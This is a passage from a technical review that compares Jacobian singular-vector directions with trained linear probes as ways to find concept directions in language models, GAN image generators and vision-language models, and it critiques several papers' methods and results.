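The maps also have very low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when only one direction has any gain. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first text token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At a stable rank of 1.01, the top direction accounts for about 99% of the total squared gain. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks, especially in Qwen.

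Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. That may be true, but stable rank alone cannot establish it. A singular vector's contribution to the output is

σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ,

which depends on the input's component along vᵢ as well as on the gain, so even the top direction may contribute little. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. A direct test would rebuild the output from the largest few terms and measure the error.

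### Reading singular vectors as words

Golden labels singular vectors in language models with nearby tokens because, unlike images, they can't be inspected by eye. This method needs no labelled examples. He decodes left singular vectors with the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final activation, and matches right singular vectors to the token embeddings with the highest cosine similarity.

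The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The left singular vectors of the linear map for this prompt decode to possible next words, including "most" and "first". Some of the right singular vectors decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", while others have no clear relation to the prompt.

Golden also decodes the map from the embeddings to the output of each layer. One table covers a Qwen 3 model that predicts "only". Golden labels it as the 8-billion-parameter model in the preprint and the 14-billion one in the final version, although the tokens are the same. At layer 22, the top singular vector for the first token decodes to "tweaking" and "CONSTANTS". The list begins with "largest", "most" and "first" by layer 25, and with "only" by layer 33. Golden leaves the early layers out of his main table because their tokens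 are unintelligible.

Decoding can fail in later layers too. In Gemma 3 4B, the second singular vector for the first token decodes to fragments such as "wachung" and "athermy" from layer 28 to layer 30. Other lists are readable but hard to interpret. One late vector in the Qwen table decodes to "Kuwait", "Jordan", "Memphis", "Edmonton", "Mississippi" and "Nile". Golden describes such lists as places with notable bridges, but someone who had not seen the prompt might label them differently.

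The clearest successes are the easiest to explain without assuming that a singular vector represents a concept. If one token's matrix supplies most of the output and has one dominant singular vector, the output must lie almost along that left singular vector, so decoding it largely repeats the model's prediction. Secondary vectors are more informative because they need not match the prediction. For the phrase "The broken", the second left singular vector in Qwen 3 4B decodes to a list that includes Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. Golden counts clear multilingual examples of this kind in 38 of the 100 phrases, and vectors dominated by word fragments in 33. These counts depend on his reading of the decoded lists, and he doesn't compare them with lists decoded from random directions.

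Such a comparison would be useful because even a meaningless direction has nearest tokens. If 128,000 token vectors (roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary) pointed in random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, the best match to another random direction would have a cosine of about 0.08. Real token vectors cluster, so the right baseline could be higher. The token tables list words without cosines, so it is hard to tell a close match from the best of many poor ones.

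The arbitrary sign of a singular vector matters here as well, because uᵢ and −uᵢ decode to different words. The sensible choice is the sign for which vᵢᵀx is positive, because the decoded words are then those whose scores this term raises. For middle layers there is a further difficulty. Decoding with the unembedding matrix assumes that the layer already represents words as the final layer does. An unintelligible list could mean that the direction has no simple meaning, or that this is the wrong way to read it. (The Jacobian lens, covered later, uses averaged Jacobians to carry activations to the final layer before reading them through the vocabulary.)

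As a substitute for a probe, nearest-token decoding seems good for suggesting labels but poor for confirming them. It can turn up a word that nobody thought to look for, but it provides no held-out accuracy, and some concepts, such as birth year and truthfulness, have no token of their own. A researcher could check a suggested label by collecting prompts with and without the concept and testing whether activations along the singular vector separate them, but this requires the labeled data that the method was meant to avoid.

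### Steering with the whole map

Golden offers some pilot steering results as further support. He computes the detached Jacobian up to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies that map to a new prompt's embeddings, and mixes the result with the new prompt's own activation. Writing f for that activation, J⁺ for the borrowed map and x for the new embeddings, the steered activation is

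λf + (1 − λ)J⁺x.

Golden shows one prompt for each of three models. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B wrote about a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes these results as evidence that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations.

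They show that the borrowed map carries information about the bridge, but not that its singular vectors are meaningful directions. Rearranging the formula gives f + (1 − λ)(J⁺x − f), so steering changes the output in proportion to the map's error on the new prompt, and would do nothing if the map were accurate there. Where the map is nearly rank one, J⁺x lies close to the same output direction for almost any prompt, so the method would act much like an ordinary steering vector. A fair test would use many prompts and compare the full map with its top left singular vector, the steering phrase's own activation and random vectors of the same size.

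### Exact at one point

A transformer's detached Jacobian is exact at one input but can be extremely different a short distance away, whereas a ReLU denoiser without additive constants keeps the same matrix throughout a region of inputs. Golden therefore calls the transformer "pointwise linear." He argues that this limitation matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so there is no obvious need to know what the model would do with a vector halfway between two words.

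This is a reasonable defence of the map as an account of one prediction, because the terms σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ, summed over singular vectors and tokens, add up to the output whether or not the map holds for other inputs. But it doesn't help predict what would happen if the input changed. The smallest realistic change to a prompt usually replaces a whole token, which is a large step in embedding space, and Golden has to recompute the map for every new sequence.

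The reply also applies only to the embeddings. Researchers usually train probes, ablate directions and add steering vectors in the middle of a network, where activations are not restricted to a fixed list of vectors. If someone removed v₁ from an activation x with every gate and attention weight frozen, the output would change by exactly −σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁. In the real network, the gates and attention weights would change too, so the change in the output could be much larger or smaller. Measuring both changes across many activations would show how well the detached map predicts the effects of interventions.

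### No comparison with probes

The final version of the paper mentions linear probes once, in a list of earlier work in its introduction. It does not train a probe or compare one with a singular vector, so its results leave open whether the directions that compose an output are also the ones a probe would use to detect a concept.

The method could support such a comparison if it used the appropriate map and the appropriate singular vectors, left or right. The layer-by-layer tables decode left singular vectors of the map from embeddings to a layer. These describe what the earlier layers write into the activation, so their natural counterpart is a difference of means. A probe reads from the activation, so its counterparts are the right singular vectors of the map from that layer to the output. This second map is worth computing in both its detached and ordinary forms, because a probe direction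 with no gain in the detached map but a large gain in the ordinary one might carry information that the model uses only to set its gates, normalisers or attention.

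## Image generators: Jacobian directions and labelled attributes

Researchers were comparing label-free and supervised directions in image generators several years before Golden's work on language models. Most of them used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator G turns a latent code z, usually a few hundred random numbers, into an image. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real photographs. To edit an image, a researcher moves the code along a direction n, generates G(z + αn) and looks at what changed.

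An attribute classifier can check thousands of edited images in place of a person. *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two common scores: how often a classifier detects the intended attribute after the edit, and how often it finds the other attributes unchanged. Both scores work for any direction, whether it came from an SVD or from labels.

Two complications of the worked example also don't arise with latent codes. The numbers in a code are usually drawn independently from the same normal distribution, so codes vary equally along every direction, and any sensitive direction is also a used one. The covariance matrix is the identity, so a concept's reading and writing directions are the same.

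### Singular vectors of the generator

In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) computed the right singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian. Others later reused this idea to steer language models. Different singular vectors produce image changes that are perpendicular to each other in pixel space. For one generated face, the first two vectors changed hair length and the direction the face pointed, and the third shortened the fringe.

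These directions were only valid near the starting code, so Ramesh and colleagues traced curved paths by taking a small step along a singular vector, recomputing the SVD and repeating. Usually only one or two attributes changed at any point on a path, but which ones depended on the location. Following the top vector from four different faces changed the viewing angle of one, the gender of another, and the hair length and hair colour of the other two. In a GAN trained on simple white shapes, a square shrank, morphed into a heart, grew and began to rotate along a single path. No fixed probe direction could match the top singular vector throughout such a path.

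They then added a training penalty that pushes the top singular vectors towards fixed coordinate axes. They measured how well a linear classifier could tell from the codes which factor differed between two images, using the white shapes because their true factors are known. The penalised GAN scored 92.3 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for principal component analysis and 99.2 for β-VAE, a different kind of generative model. Some attributes still spread over several axes. In a face model with 16 aligned axes, three changed hair darkness and another three changed smiling.

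LowRankGAN, a 2021 method by Zhu and colleagues, starts from JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors. As *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) describes it, the method splits this matrix into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S by minimising

‖L‖\* + γ‖S‖₁, with L + S = JᵀJ.

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, and the second is γ times the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. L should keep the few directions that matter, and S should hold the rest. In the 2022 paper's experiment, however, the rank of L kept falling as γ decreased, and it did not level off until S was more than half the size of the original matrix. There was therefore no natural choice of γ, and the number of directions L keeps depends heavily on the value chosen.

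The claim that most directions have little effect is less controversial. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) reports that the distribution of its Jacobians' singular values has a sharp peak near zero, so most small changes to the code barely affect the output.

### The first weight matrix

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, present SeFa (semantic factorization), which analyses the generator's first step instead of the Jacobian of the whole generator. In many GANs this step is y = Az + b, where z is the code, so moving the code by αn changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code. They choose the unit directions n that maximise ‖An‖², which are the top right singular vectors of A. The calculation takes less than a second and needs no images. In StyleGAN, which feeds the code into every layer, they stack the corresponding weight matrices of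 the layers they want to study.

Because A is the same for every code, SeFa's directions don't drift as those of Ramesh and colleagues do. But a large change after the first step may not produce a large change in the image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, offer some support for relying on the first step alone. In BigGAN, which generates many classes of object, later layers strongly amplified the top directions of the first few layers. This was not true after Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights, so the agreement between layers seems to come from training.

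Shen and Zhou also asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five StyleGAN-type models. In the lowest layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 directions, depending on the model, visibly changed the image, and the annotators found nearly all of those meaningful. For cars, low layers mostly controlled rotation, middle layers shape, and high layers colour.

### Directions from labelled faces

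In *InterFaceGAN*, the supervised method in this comparison, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a classifier trained on labelled celebrity photographs. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear support vector machine to the latent codes of 70% of them. This finds the hyperplane that best separates the high-scoring codes from the low-scoring ones. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane is the attribute's direction, and it is a linear probe on the latent code.

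For PGGAN, a face generator with a 512-number code, every probe classified more than 95% of the held-out faces correctly, but those faces were also extreme cases. Accuracy was above 75% on the 480,000 less clear-cut faces.

The probes for gender, age and eyeglasses overlapped, much as the attributes do in the training photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. This is because, if two attribute scores are linear in an uncorrelated code, with unit directions n₁ and n₂, their correlation is exactly n₁ᵀn₂. Shen and colleagues reduced the overlap by replacing n₁ with n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. Before this correction, making a face older also tended to make it male.

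As in the worked example, perpendicular singular vectors could not match all of these overlapping probes.

### SeFa against InterFaceGAN

Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on PGGAN. They moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction and measured how an attribute classifier's scores changed. In the table below, positive gender values mean more male and positive age values mean older.

| Direction | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses |
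|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

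SeFa's label-free pose direction was about as good as InterFaceGAN's supervised one. Its gender direction had nearly the same effect on gender as InterFaceGAN's but was much less specific. It changed age 84% as much as it changed gender, compared with 34% for InterFaceGAN's.

SeFa's age direction made faces older and more female, while its gender direction made them older and more male, which looks like the same problem of overlapping directions. If the steps in the table were equally long and their effects are additive, a step of the same length that combines the two directions could raise the gender score by about 0.53 without changing age. A different combination could raise the age score by 0.50 without changing gender. SeFa may therefore have found roughly the right plane but used axes that don't match age and gender. Finding the combinations that do match would still require labels.

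SeFa failed more clearly on eyeglasses. Its rows for gender and glasses are identical, so it apparently used the same direction for both, although Shen and Zhou write that age and eyeglasses share a direction. They explain that glasses change the image too little to satisfy an objective that rewards large changes. InterFaceGAN did better, but even its glasses direction changed gender more than glasses. The failure may be specific to this model, since Shen and Zhou removed glasses from photographs with a SeFa direction in StyleGAN.

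SeFa also found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness. InterFaceGAN had no classifier for any of these, and hairstyle is not a yes-or-no attribute.

The scoring probably favours InterFaceGAN somewhat, because the classifier that graded the edits was the same type as the one that supplied InterFaceGAN's labels and was trained on the same kind of photographs. A more basic limitation here is that Shen and Zhou compare the directions' effects on images but don't report the angles between the directions.

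### Why attributes should favour high gains

The chain rule suggests what those angles might look like. Let g be the gradient of an attribute score with respect to the pixels. The gradient with respect to the code is then

Jᵀg = σ₁(u₁ᵀg)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀg)v₂ + …

Each singular vector's weight is its gain multiplied by how much the attribute depends on the corresponding image change. By Stein's lemma, a least-squares probe for the score estimates the average of this gradient over codes. (A support vector machine fitted to extreme cases need not give exactly the same direction.)

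Attribute directions should therefore tend to align with high-gain singular vectors, unless the attribute depends mainly on low-gain image changes. Glasses could be an exception, since they alter few pixels but a glasses classifier is very sensitive to those pixels. If the output were the glasses score instead of the whole image, the glasses direction would rank first.

### Published axes among the top eigenvectors

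Wang and Ponce tested whether directions that people had already found interpretable have high gains. They replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network. They then computed the matrix H that gives the squared LPIPS distance for a small change in the code. H equals JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the generator followed by that network, so the eigenvectors of H are again the right singular vectors of J.

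A few eigenvectors dominated in every GAN that Wang and Ponce tested. In BigGAN, the top 10 of 256 accounted for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and in a StyleGAN2 face model, the top 7 of 512 did. The gains were also fairly consistent across codes. When Wang and Ponce took eigenvectors from one code and measured their effect at another, the logarithms of the measured and original gains had an average correlation of 0.93 in BigGAN and 0.62 to 0.73 in StyleGAN's original latent space. They could therefore average H over many codes. This is compatible with the drifting paths of Ramesh and colleagues, since a high-gain subspace can stay fixed while the individual vectors rotate within it.

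They first examined axes from Voynov and Babenko, who had trained one network to propose shifts of the code and another to recognise which shift had produced a given pair of images. People then named the useful axes. In PGGAN, every named axis changed the image significantly faster than random directions did, and each aligned significantly with one to three eigenvectors, all among the top 60 of 512. The edits looked very similar when restricted to those 60 eigenvectors. Keeping only the one to three best-matching eigenvectors altered the edits more, although the named attribute seemed to be preserved.

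In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles and colleagues (2020) found a second set of axes by looking for coordinates where changing one does not alter the effect of changing another. Wang and Ponce measured the share of each BigGAN axis's squared length that lay in the span of the top ten eigenvectors. This share was over 95% for all but one of the axes that Peebles and colleagues had reported as interpretable, but averaged only 10% for the others. Random directions in BigGAN's 128-dimensional noise space would average about 8%.

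Individual eigenvectors matched less consistently. For three axes that edit images of golden retrievers, the best single eigenvector accounted for 99%, 85% and 50% of the axis's squared length. Wang and Ponce attribute the splitting of an axis across several eigenvectors to nearly equal eigenvalues. The fourth and fifth eigenvalues, counting from zero, were 8.3 and 7.4, while those on either side were 17.6 and 5.6.

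This is good evidence that the interpretable axes lie in the high-gain subspace. However, neither set of directions came from a probe for a labelled concept, and people named them only afterwards. The methods also partly guarantee the result, because Voynov and Babenko's second network could not have recognised a shift that left the image unchanged, and people can name a direction only if it visibly changes the image.

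High-gain directions were no easier to describe than random ones. In a study of four GANs, Wang and Ponce showed 185 people edits along the top ten eigenvectors, the bottom ten, and random directions perpendicular to the top 15. Participants saw a change 93.5% of the time for the top vectors, 89.8% for the random directions, and 48.5% for the bottom vectors, even though the steps along the top vectors were 5 to 10 times shorter. They rated the top vectors' effects as slightly more consistent between images than the random directions' effects, but found the two about equally hard to describe (4.91 for the top vectors and 4.82 for the random directions on a nine-point scale).

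Plain cosines are also unreliable here because there are many low-gain directions. Adding a vector with almost no gain to an interpretable axis hardly changes the edit, but it can greatly change the axis's angle to other directions. A probe and a singular vector could therefore have a low cosine and still produce nearly identical edits. A proper comparison between InterFaceGAN's probes and the generator's singular vectors would first project both onto the high-gain subspace, which none of these papers does.

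### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many steps, so it has a different Jacobian at each step. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) analyses the model's estimate of the clean image as a function of the noisy one. It assumes that real images lie on several perpendicular subspaces, each with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Under that assumption, at every noise level, the Jacobian of the best possible estimate has a rank of at most the sum of the subspaces' dimensions. The estimate is also approximately linear near each noisy image, which may allow longer straight-line edits than Ramesh and colleagues could make in a GAN.

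The theorem would explain why a few directions control the image, but not why any of them should match a labelled attribute. Suppose all images lie on one subspace and vary equally in every direction within it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' formula for the best possible denoiser then gives every direction in the subspace the same gain, so the SVD would recover the subspace but would not single out any directions within it.

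## Relations between words: concept directions from an inverted Jacobian

Someone has to look at the edited pictures to name the directions that an SVD finds in an image generator, whereas facts in a language model come with labels. For a relation such as "is located in the country of", a researcher can compute a Jacobian from cities to countries and apply its inverse to "France" to get a direction for cities in France. The same labelled facts can train a linear probe, so researchers can test the two directions against each other.

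### Linear relational embeddings

In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object of the relation "plays the instrument". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from one to the other. They write s for the activation at the subject's last token, usually in an early or middle layer, and o for the final-layer activation that predicts the object. For each of eight example prompts they compute Jᵢ, the Jacobian of o with respect to s, and then average:

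W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of (oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ).

The map o ≈ Ws + b is a linear relational embedding (LRE). It should hold for every subject of the relation, whereas each of Golden's detached maps holds for one prompt. Averaging Jacobians can cancel opposite effects, as in the worked example, but this is less of a risk when every prompt expresses the same relation.

W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for the sport an athlete plays, and 4.2 times for a country's capital. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a constant, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. A Jacobian can evidently predict the direction of a large change roughly right even when its estimate of the size is far off.

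With that correction, the LRE predicted the same next token as GPT-J for over 60% of subjects in almost half of 47 relations. It also outperformed a linear regression trained on eight examples, which suggests that the Jacobian supplies information that so few examples can't. But the LRE for company CEOs matched GPT-J only 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Newer models show the same spread. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5% agreement for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo 3 7B. It also cautions that some scores are too high because only the first token of the answer counts. For example, OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people in the relation between people and their universities.

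Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map in reverse. To change the predicted object from o to o′, they added

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to the subject's activation, where W† is an approximate inverse of W. When they chose the layer and the form of the inverse to make these edits work best, the new object became GPT-J's top prediction 81% of the time, averaged over relations.

### From "France" to a direction

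In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) use the reversed map to find directions for concepts, which they call linear relational concepts (LRCs). They find the direction for "located in France" in Llama 2 7B as follows.

1. **Subject activation.** Give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in the country of" and record the activation s at the last token of "Paris" in layer 17.
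2. **Mean Jacobian.** Do the same for 20 prompts, spread across countries, that the model completes correctly. Average the Jacobians from s to the object's activation in layer 21 to get W, and compute b as before. If a country's name has several tokens, use the mean of their activations.
3. **Truncated inverse.** Compute the SVD of W, keep the 192 largest of its 4,096 singular values, and invert only those. The result is W†, called a low-rank pseudo-inverse.
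4. **Object centroid.** Average the layer-21 activations of "France" over the training prompts with that answer. Call the average ō.
5. **Concept direction.** Compute W†(ō − b) and scale it to length one.

To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its activation with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest.

The bias b is roughly the average object activation minus W times the average subject activation. Subtracting it leaves two parts: the difference between France and the average country, and a part that is the same for every country. The shared part hardly affects which country scores highest. The part specific to France is a difference of means between objects, which W† maps back to the subject. In the terms of the worked example, the result is a writing direction. According to the map, W†(o′ − o) produces the desired change in the object better than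 any other change to the subject within the 192 retained dimensions.

### What the truncation discards

Written out with the SVD, the unscaled concept direction is

W†(ō − b) = Σ (1/σᵢ)(uᵢᵀ(ō − b))vᵢ, summed over the k largest singular values.

Each term is divided by its gain, so a direction with a tiny gain gets a huge weight unless the truncation removes it.

Suppose activations have three numbers, b is zero, and W has gains of 2, 1 and 0.01 on the three axes. Let the centroid be (2, 1, 0.1) for France and (2, −1, −0.1) for Germany, where the last number is mostly noise. The full inverse gives (1, 1, 10) for France and (1, −1, −10) for Germany. Both lie mostly along axis 3, which barely affects the output. With k = 2, the directions are instead (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). After these are scaled to unit length, a city with activation (1, 0.8, 0.3) scores 1.27 for France and 0.14 for Germany.

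The truncation also makes edits more effective. With the full inverse, changing France to Germany means moving along (0, −1, −10), and a step of length one in that direction moves the output by only 0.1. With k = 2, the step is along (0, −1, 0) and moves the output by 1. With k = 1, however, both countries get the direction (1, 0, 0). The top singular vector has the largest gain, but it can't distinguish France from Germany in this example because both have the same value along it.

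Chanin and colleagues found that performance in Llama 2 7B peaked at a rank of about 200, which discards over 95% of the singular vectors. The best rank depends on the relation, and in GPT-J Hernandez and colleagues chose ranks from 17, for the gender of a name, to 243, for the antonym of an adjective. Truncation treats every direction below the cut-off as noise. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong. A direction may have a low average gain because its effects cancel across examples, or because the model responds only to larger changes along it.

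### Against trained classifiers

For the comparison with probes, Chanin and colleagues used the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, which has 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. They excluded relations in which every subject has a different object, because the objects in the test set would not appear in training. This left 39 relations. They used half of the facts in each relation for training and half for testing, with five random splits.

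They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the subject activations as the main probe. A simpler baseline averaged the activations of all subjects with a given object. They then tested whether each kind of direction could change the model's answer. At every layer, they subtracted the direction for the true object from the subject's activation and added the direction for another object. An edit counted as a success if the new object became more probable than the original.

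| Direction | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: answer changed | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: answer changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LRC | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| LRC, final layer and first token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average activation | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The LRC's accuracy advantage is less secure than it appears in the table. In Llama, an LRC that ends at the final layer, as the original LRE does, scored only one point above the SVM, so much of the gain depends on where the map ends. The table also gives every relation equal weight. When Chanin and colleagues weighted every fact equally instead, the LRC's lead in Llama shrank to between 2 and 4 points but remained statistically significant. In GPT-J, the SVM was more accurate in two of the five splits.

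The LRC's advantage in changing answers is more robust. With every fact weighted equally, the LRC outperformed the SVM by 9.6 to 16.5 points in all five splits for both models. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a direction that corrects for noise can classify well but steer poorly.

The low score for average activations isn't evidence against the difference of means, even though subtracting one average from another gives nearly the same direction. Chanin and colleagues scale each average to length one before subtracting, but they don't rescale the difference. If two averages have a cosine of 0.9, their difference has a length of 0.45, compared with 1.41 for two perpendicular directions. Average activations usually share a large common component, so the steps for this baseline were probably much smaller than for the others.

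GPT-J and Llama 2 are now old models. More important for the comparison with singular vectors, the method needs labels: a relation chosen in advance and training examples sorted by their objects. Every LRC also lies in the span of the top 192 right singular vectors by construction, so that overlap is not a finding, and none of those vectors needs to match a concept on its own. The experiment shows that a local map combined with labels can give a better concept direction than a probe trained on labels alone, but not that the top singular vectors are concepts.

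Chanin and colleagues also computed LRCs from maps based on a single training example. Accuracy was 31% when that example had the same object as the concept and 69% when it had a different object. They had expected the opposite and have no explanation, but the formula suggests one. For a map based on Paris alone, b = o − Ws. If Paris also supplies the centroid, then W†(ō − b) = W†Ws, which is the activation for Paris projected onto the top singular vectors. This direction no longer contains any contrast between France and other countries. If this explanation is right, the high-gain subspace is of little use for classification without a labelled contrast inside it.

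A useful control would be to train the SVM only on the activations' components along the top 192 singular vectors, and again on their components along 192 random directions. If the first SVM matched the LRC, much of the LRC's performance would be due to the SVD.

Deriving a map from the model's own Jacobian also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the decoded information in a given prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that England's capital is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model's top prediction was correct only 2% of the time. The LRE, estimated from ordinary prompts, ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time when applied to the activation for the subject, such as "England". The correct fact could therefore be decoded in many prompts where the model didn't express it.

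### Matrix and bias

An LRC inverts W, so it matters how much of a relation W encodes without b. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed the bias from LREs for GPT-J, predicting o ≈ Ws. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as a noun and its plural, W alone did nearly as well as the full LRE, matching the model's prediction 90% of the time compared with 95%. On other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. Xia and Kalita found a similar contrast in Llama-7b, including in other languages. They did not test interventions, so it is unclear whether inverting the word-form matrices would also give unusually good steering directions.

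For facts, the matrix seems to carry information about the subject, while the bias selects the kind of answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The LRE for capitals got 12 right. When they replaced its term Ws with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it still got 12 capitals right. The bias alone got none. Swapping the terms also made little difference for athletes' sports and playing positions.

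In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without using Jacobians. They fitted a linear decoder to the correct answers for each relation, then applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Several pairs of decoders were surprisingly interchangeable, with accuracy above 70% on a relation they were not fitted to. For example, the decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree and a character trait overlapped. They conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than individual relations.

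If that also holds for Jacobians, an LRC for "located in France" may be a direction for "French" instead. A probe trained only on cities could have the same problem. Testing both on French food or French speakers would show which is more specific.

### Transposing the Jacobian instead of inverting it

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compares an inverted Jacobian with a simpler alternative in vision-language models. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors and a language model answers questions about it. The paper's method, DaP, prompts the model with a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and averages the Jacobian J from the object's image vectors to an activation near the end of the model. The direction for "yellow" is then Jᵀw, where w is the row for "yellow" in the unembedding matrix.

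In terms of the SVD,

Jᵀw = Σ σᵢ(uᵢᵀw)vᵢ.

The transpose multiplies each term by its gain instead of dividing by it, as the inverse does, so low-gain directions contribute little and DaP needs no truncation. Like the rows of J, Jᵀw is a reading direction, here for the score of "yellow". If the approximation holds, it is also the most efficient steering direction, because no other step of the same length raises that score more.

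The main tests used Qwen3-VL-4B and photographs with labelled attributes. De Senneville and colleagues also built an LRC-style version that used a rank-128 pseudo-inverse and replaced unembedding rows with class averages. The table gives accuracy at choosing among four options, with 16 images per option.

| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
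| Trained probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| LRC-style inverse | 64.5% | 73.0% | 57.5% | 79.9% | 57.6% |
| DaP | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |

The inverted Jacobian again beats a trained probe on several tasks in a newer kind of model, but it does much worse on object names. DaP beats the inverted version throughout. The difference is especially large with one image per option, where DaP's accuracy on colours is 69.3% and the inverted version's is 38.2%. The two versions also represent the answers differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transposing the Jacobian instead of inverting it.

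As with LRCs, the evidence favours DaP over probes more strongly for steering than for accuracy. At a fixed step size, DaP with 16 images per colour changed the reported colour to the target 83.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 256 images per colour. DaP also had fewer side effects when De Senneville and colleagues adjusted the step sizes so that each method flipped 40% of yes-or-no answers about an attribute. It changed the model's name for the object 4.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the probe.

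The exceptions include object names, which the trained probe identified better in all five models tested, and activities in Ministral 3 8B, where the probe's accuracy was 69.5% and DaP's was 46.0%. Every linear method did poorly on some concepts. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B identified whether someone was laughing with 95% accuracy, while neither DaP nor the probes exceeded 66%.

DaP depends less on labels than LRCs do. For questions about colour or shape, randomly chosen images worked about as well as images selected by attribute. But for yes-or-no questions about single attributes, random images reduced accuracy from 73.7% to 66.7%. A person still has to choose the concept and put it into words, and the wording may produce answers about a different concept. For example, Qwen's output for "What state is this in?" was places such as California.

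The DaP Jacobians also give a direct reason not to equate top singular vectors with concepts. De Senneville and colleagues use the participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, to measure how widely the gain is spread. The ratio equals n when n directions have equal gain and the rest have none. It was 79 for the colour question, so the top singular vector can account for at most 11% of the total squared gain. (In Golden's maps for the first text token, the top vector accounted for nearly all of it.) The high-gain directions are also not specific to colour. With the bias removed, DaP's answer to the colour question could be "taxi" instead of "yellow", and a Jacobian computed for one type of attribute could classify the others well above chance. A researcher who took the colour map's top singular vectors to be colours could therefore easily mislabel them.

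## Attention and output weights: do singular vectors match features?

A local linear map changes with the input, but much of it comes from fixed weight matrices, whose singular vectors can be computed without any input. These vectors could show why an SVD and a probe agree. Two 2026 papers study such matrices at different points in a language model and seem to disagree. Singular vectors appear to match individual features in the matrices that attention heads use to compare tokens, but in the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, concept directions tend to lie along directions the matrix amplifies least. Neither result necessarily applies to a whole local map, because the singular vectors of a product of matrices are generally not those of its factors.

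### How an attention head compares tokens

An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, which determines how much information moves from one to the other. If the receiving token (the query) has activation r and the other token (the key) has activation s, the score is

ℓ = rᵀΩs,

where Ω is the head's query-key matrix. A function called the softmax turns the scores for all the keys into positive weights that add up to one. With the SVD of Ω, the score becomes

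ℓ = Σ σₖ(rᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀs).

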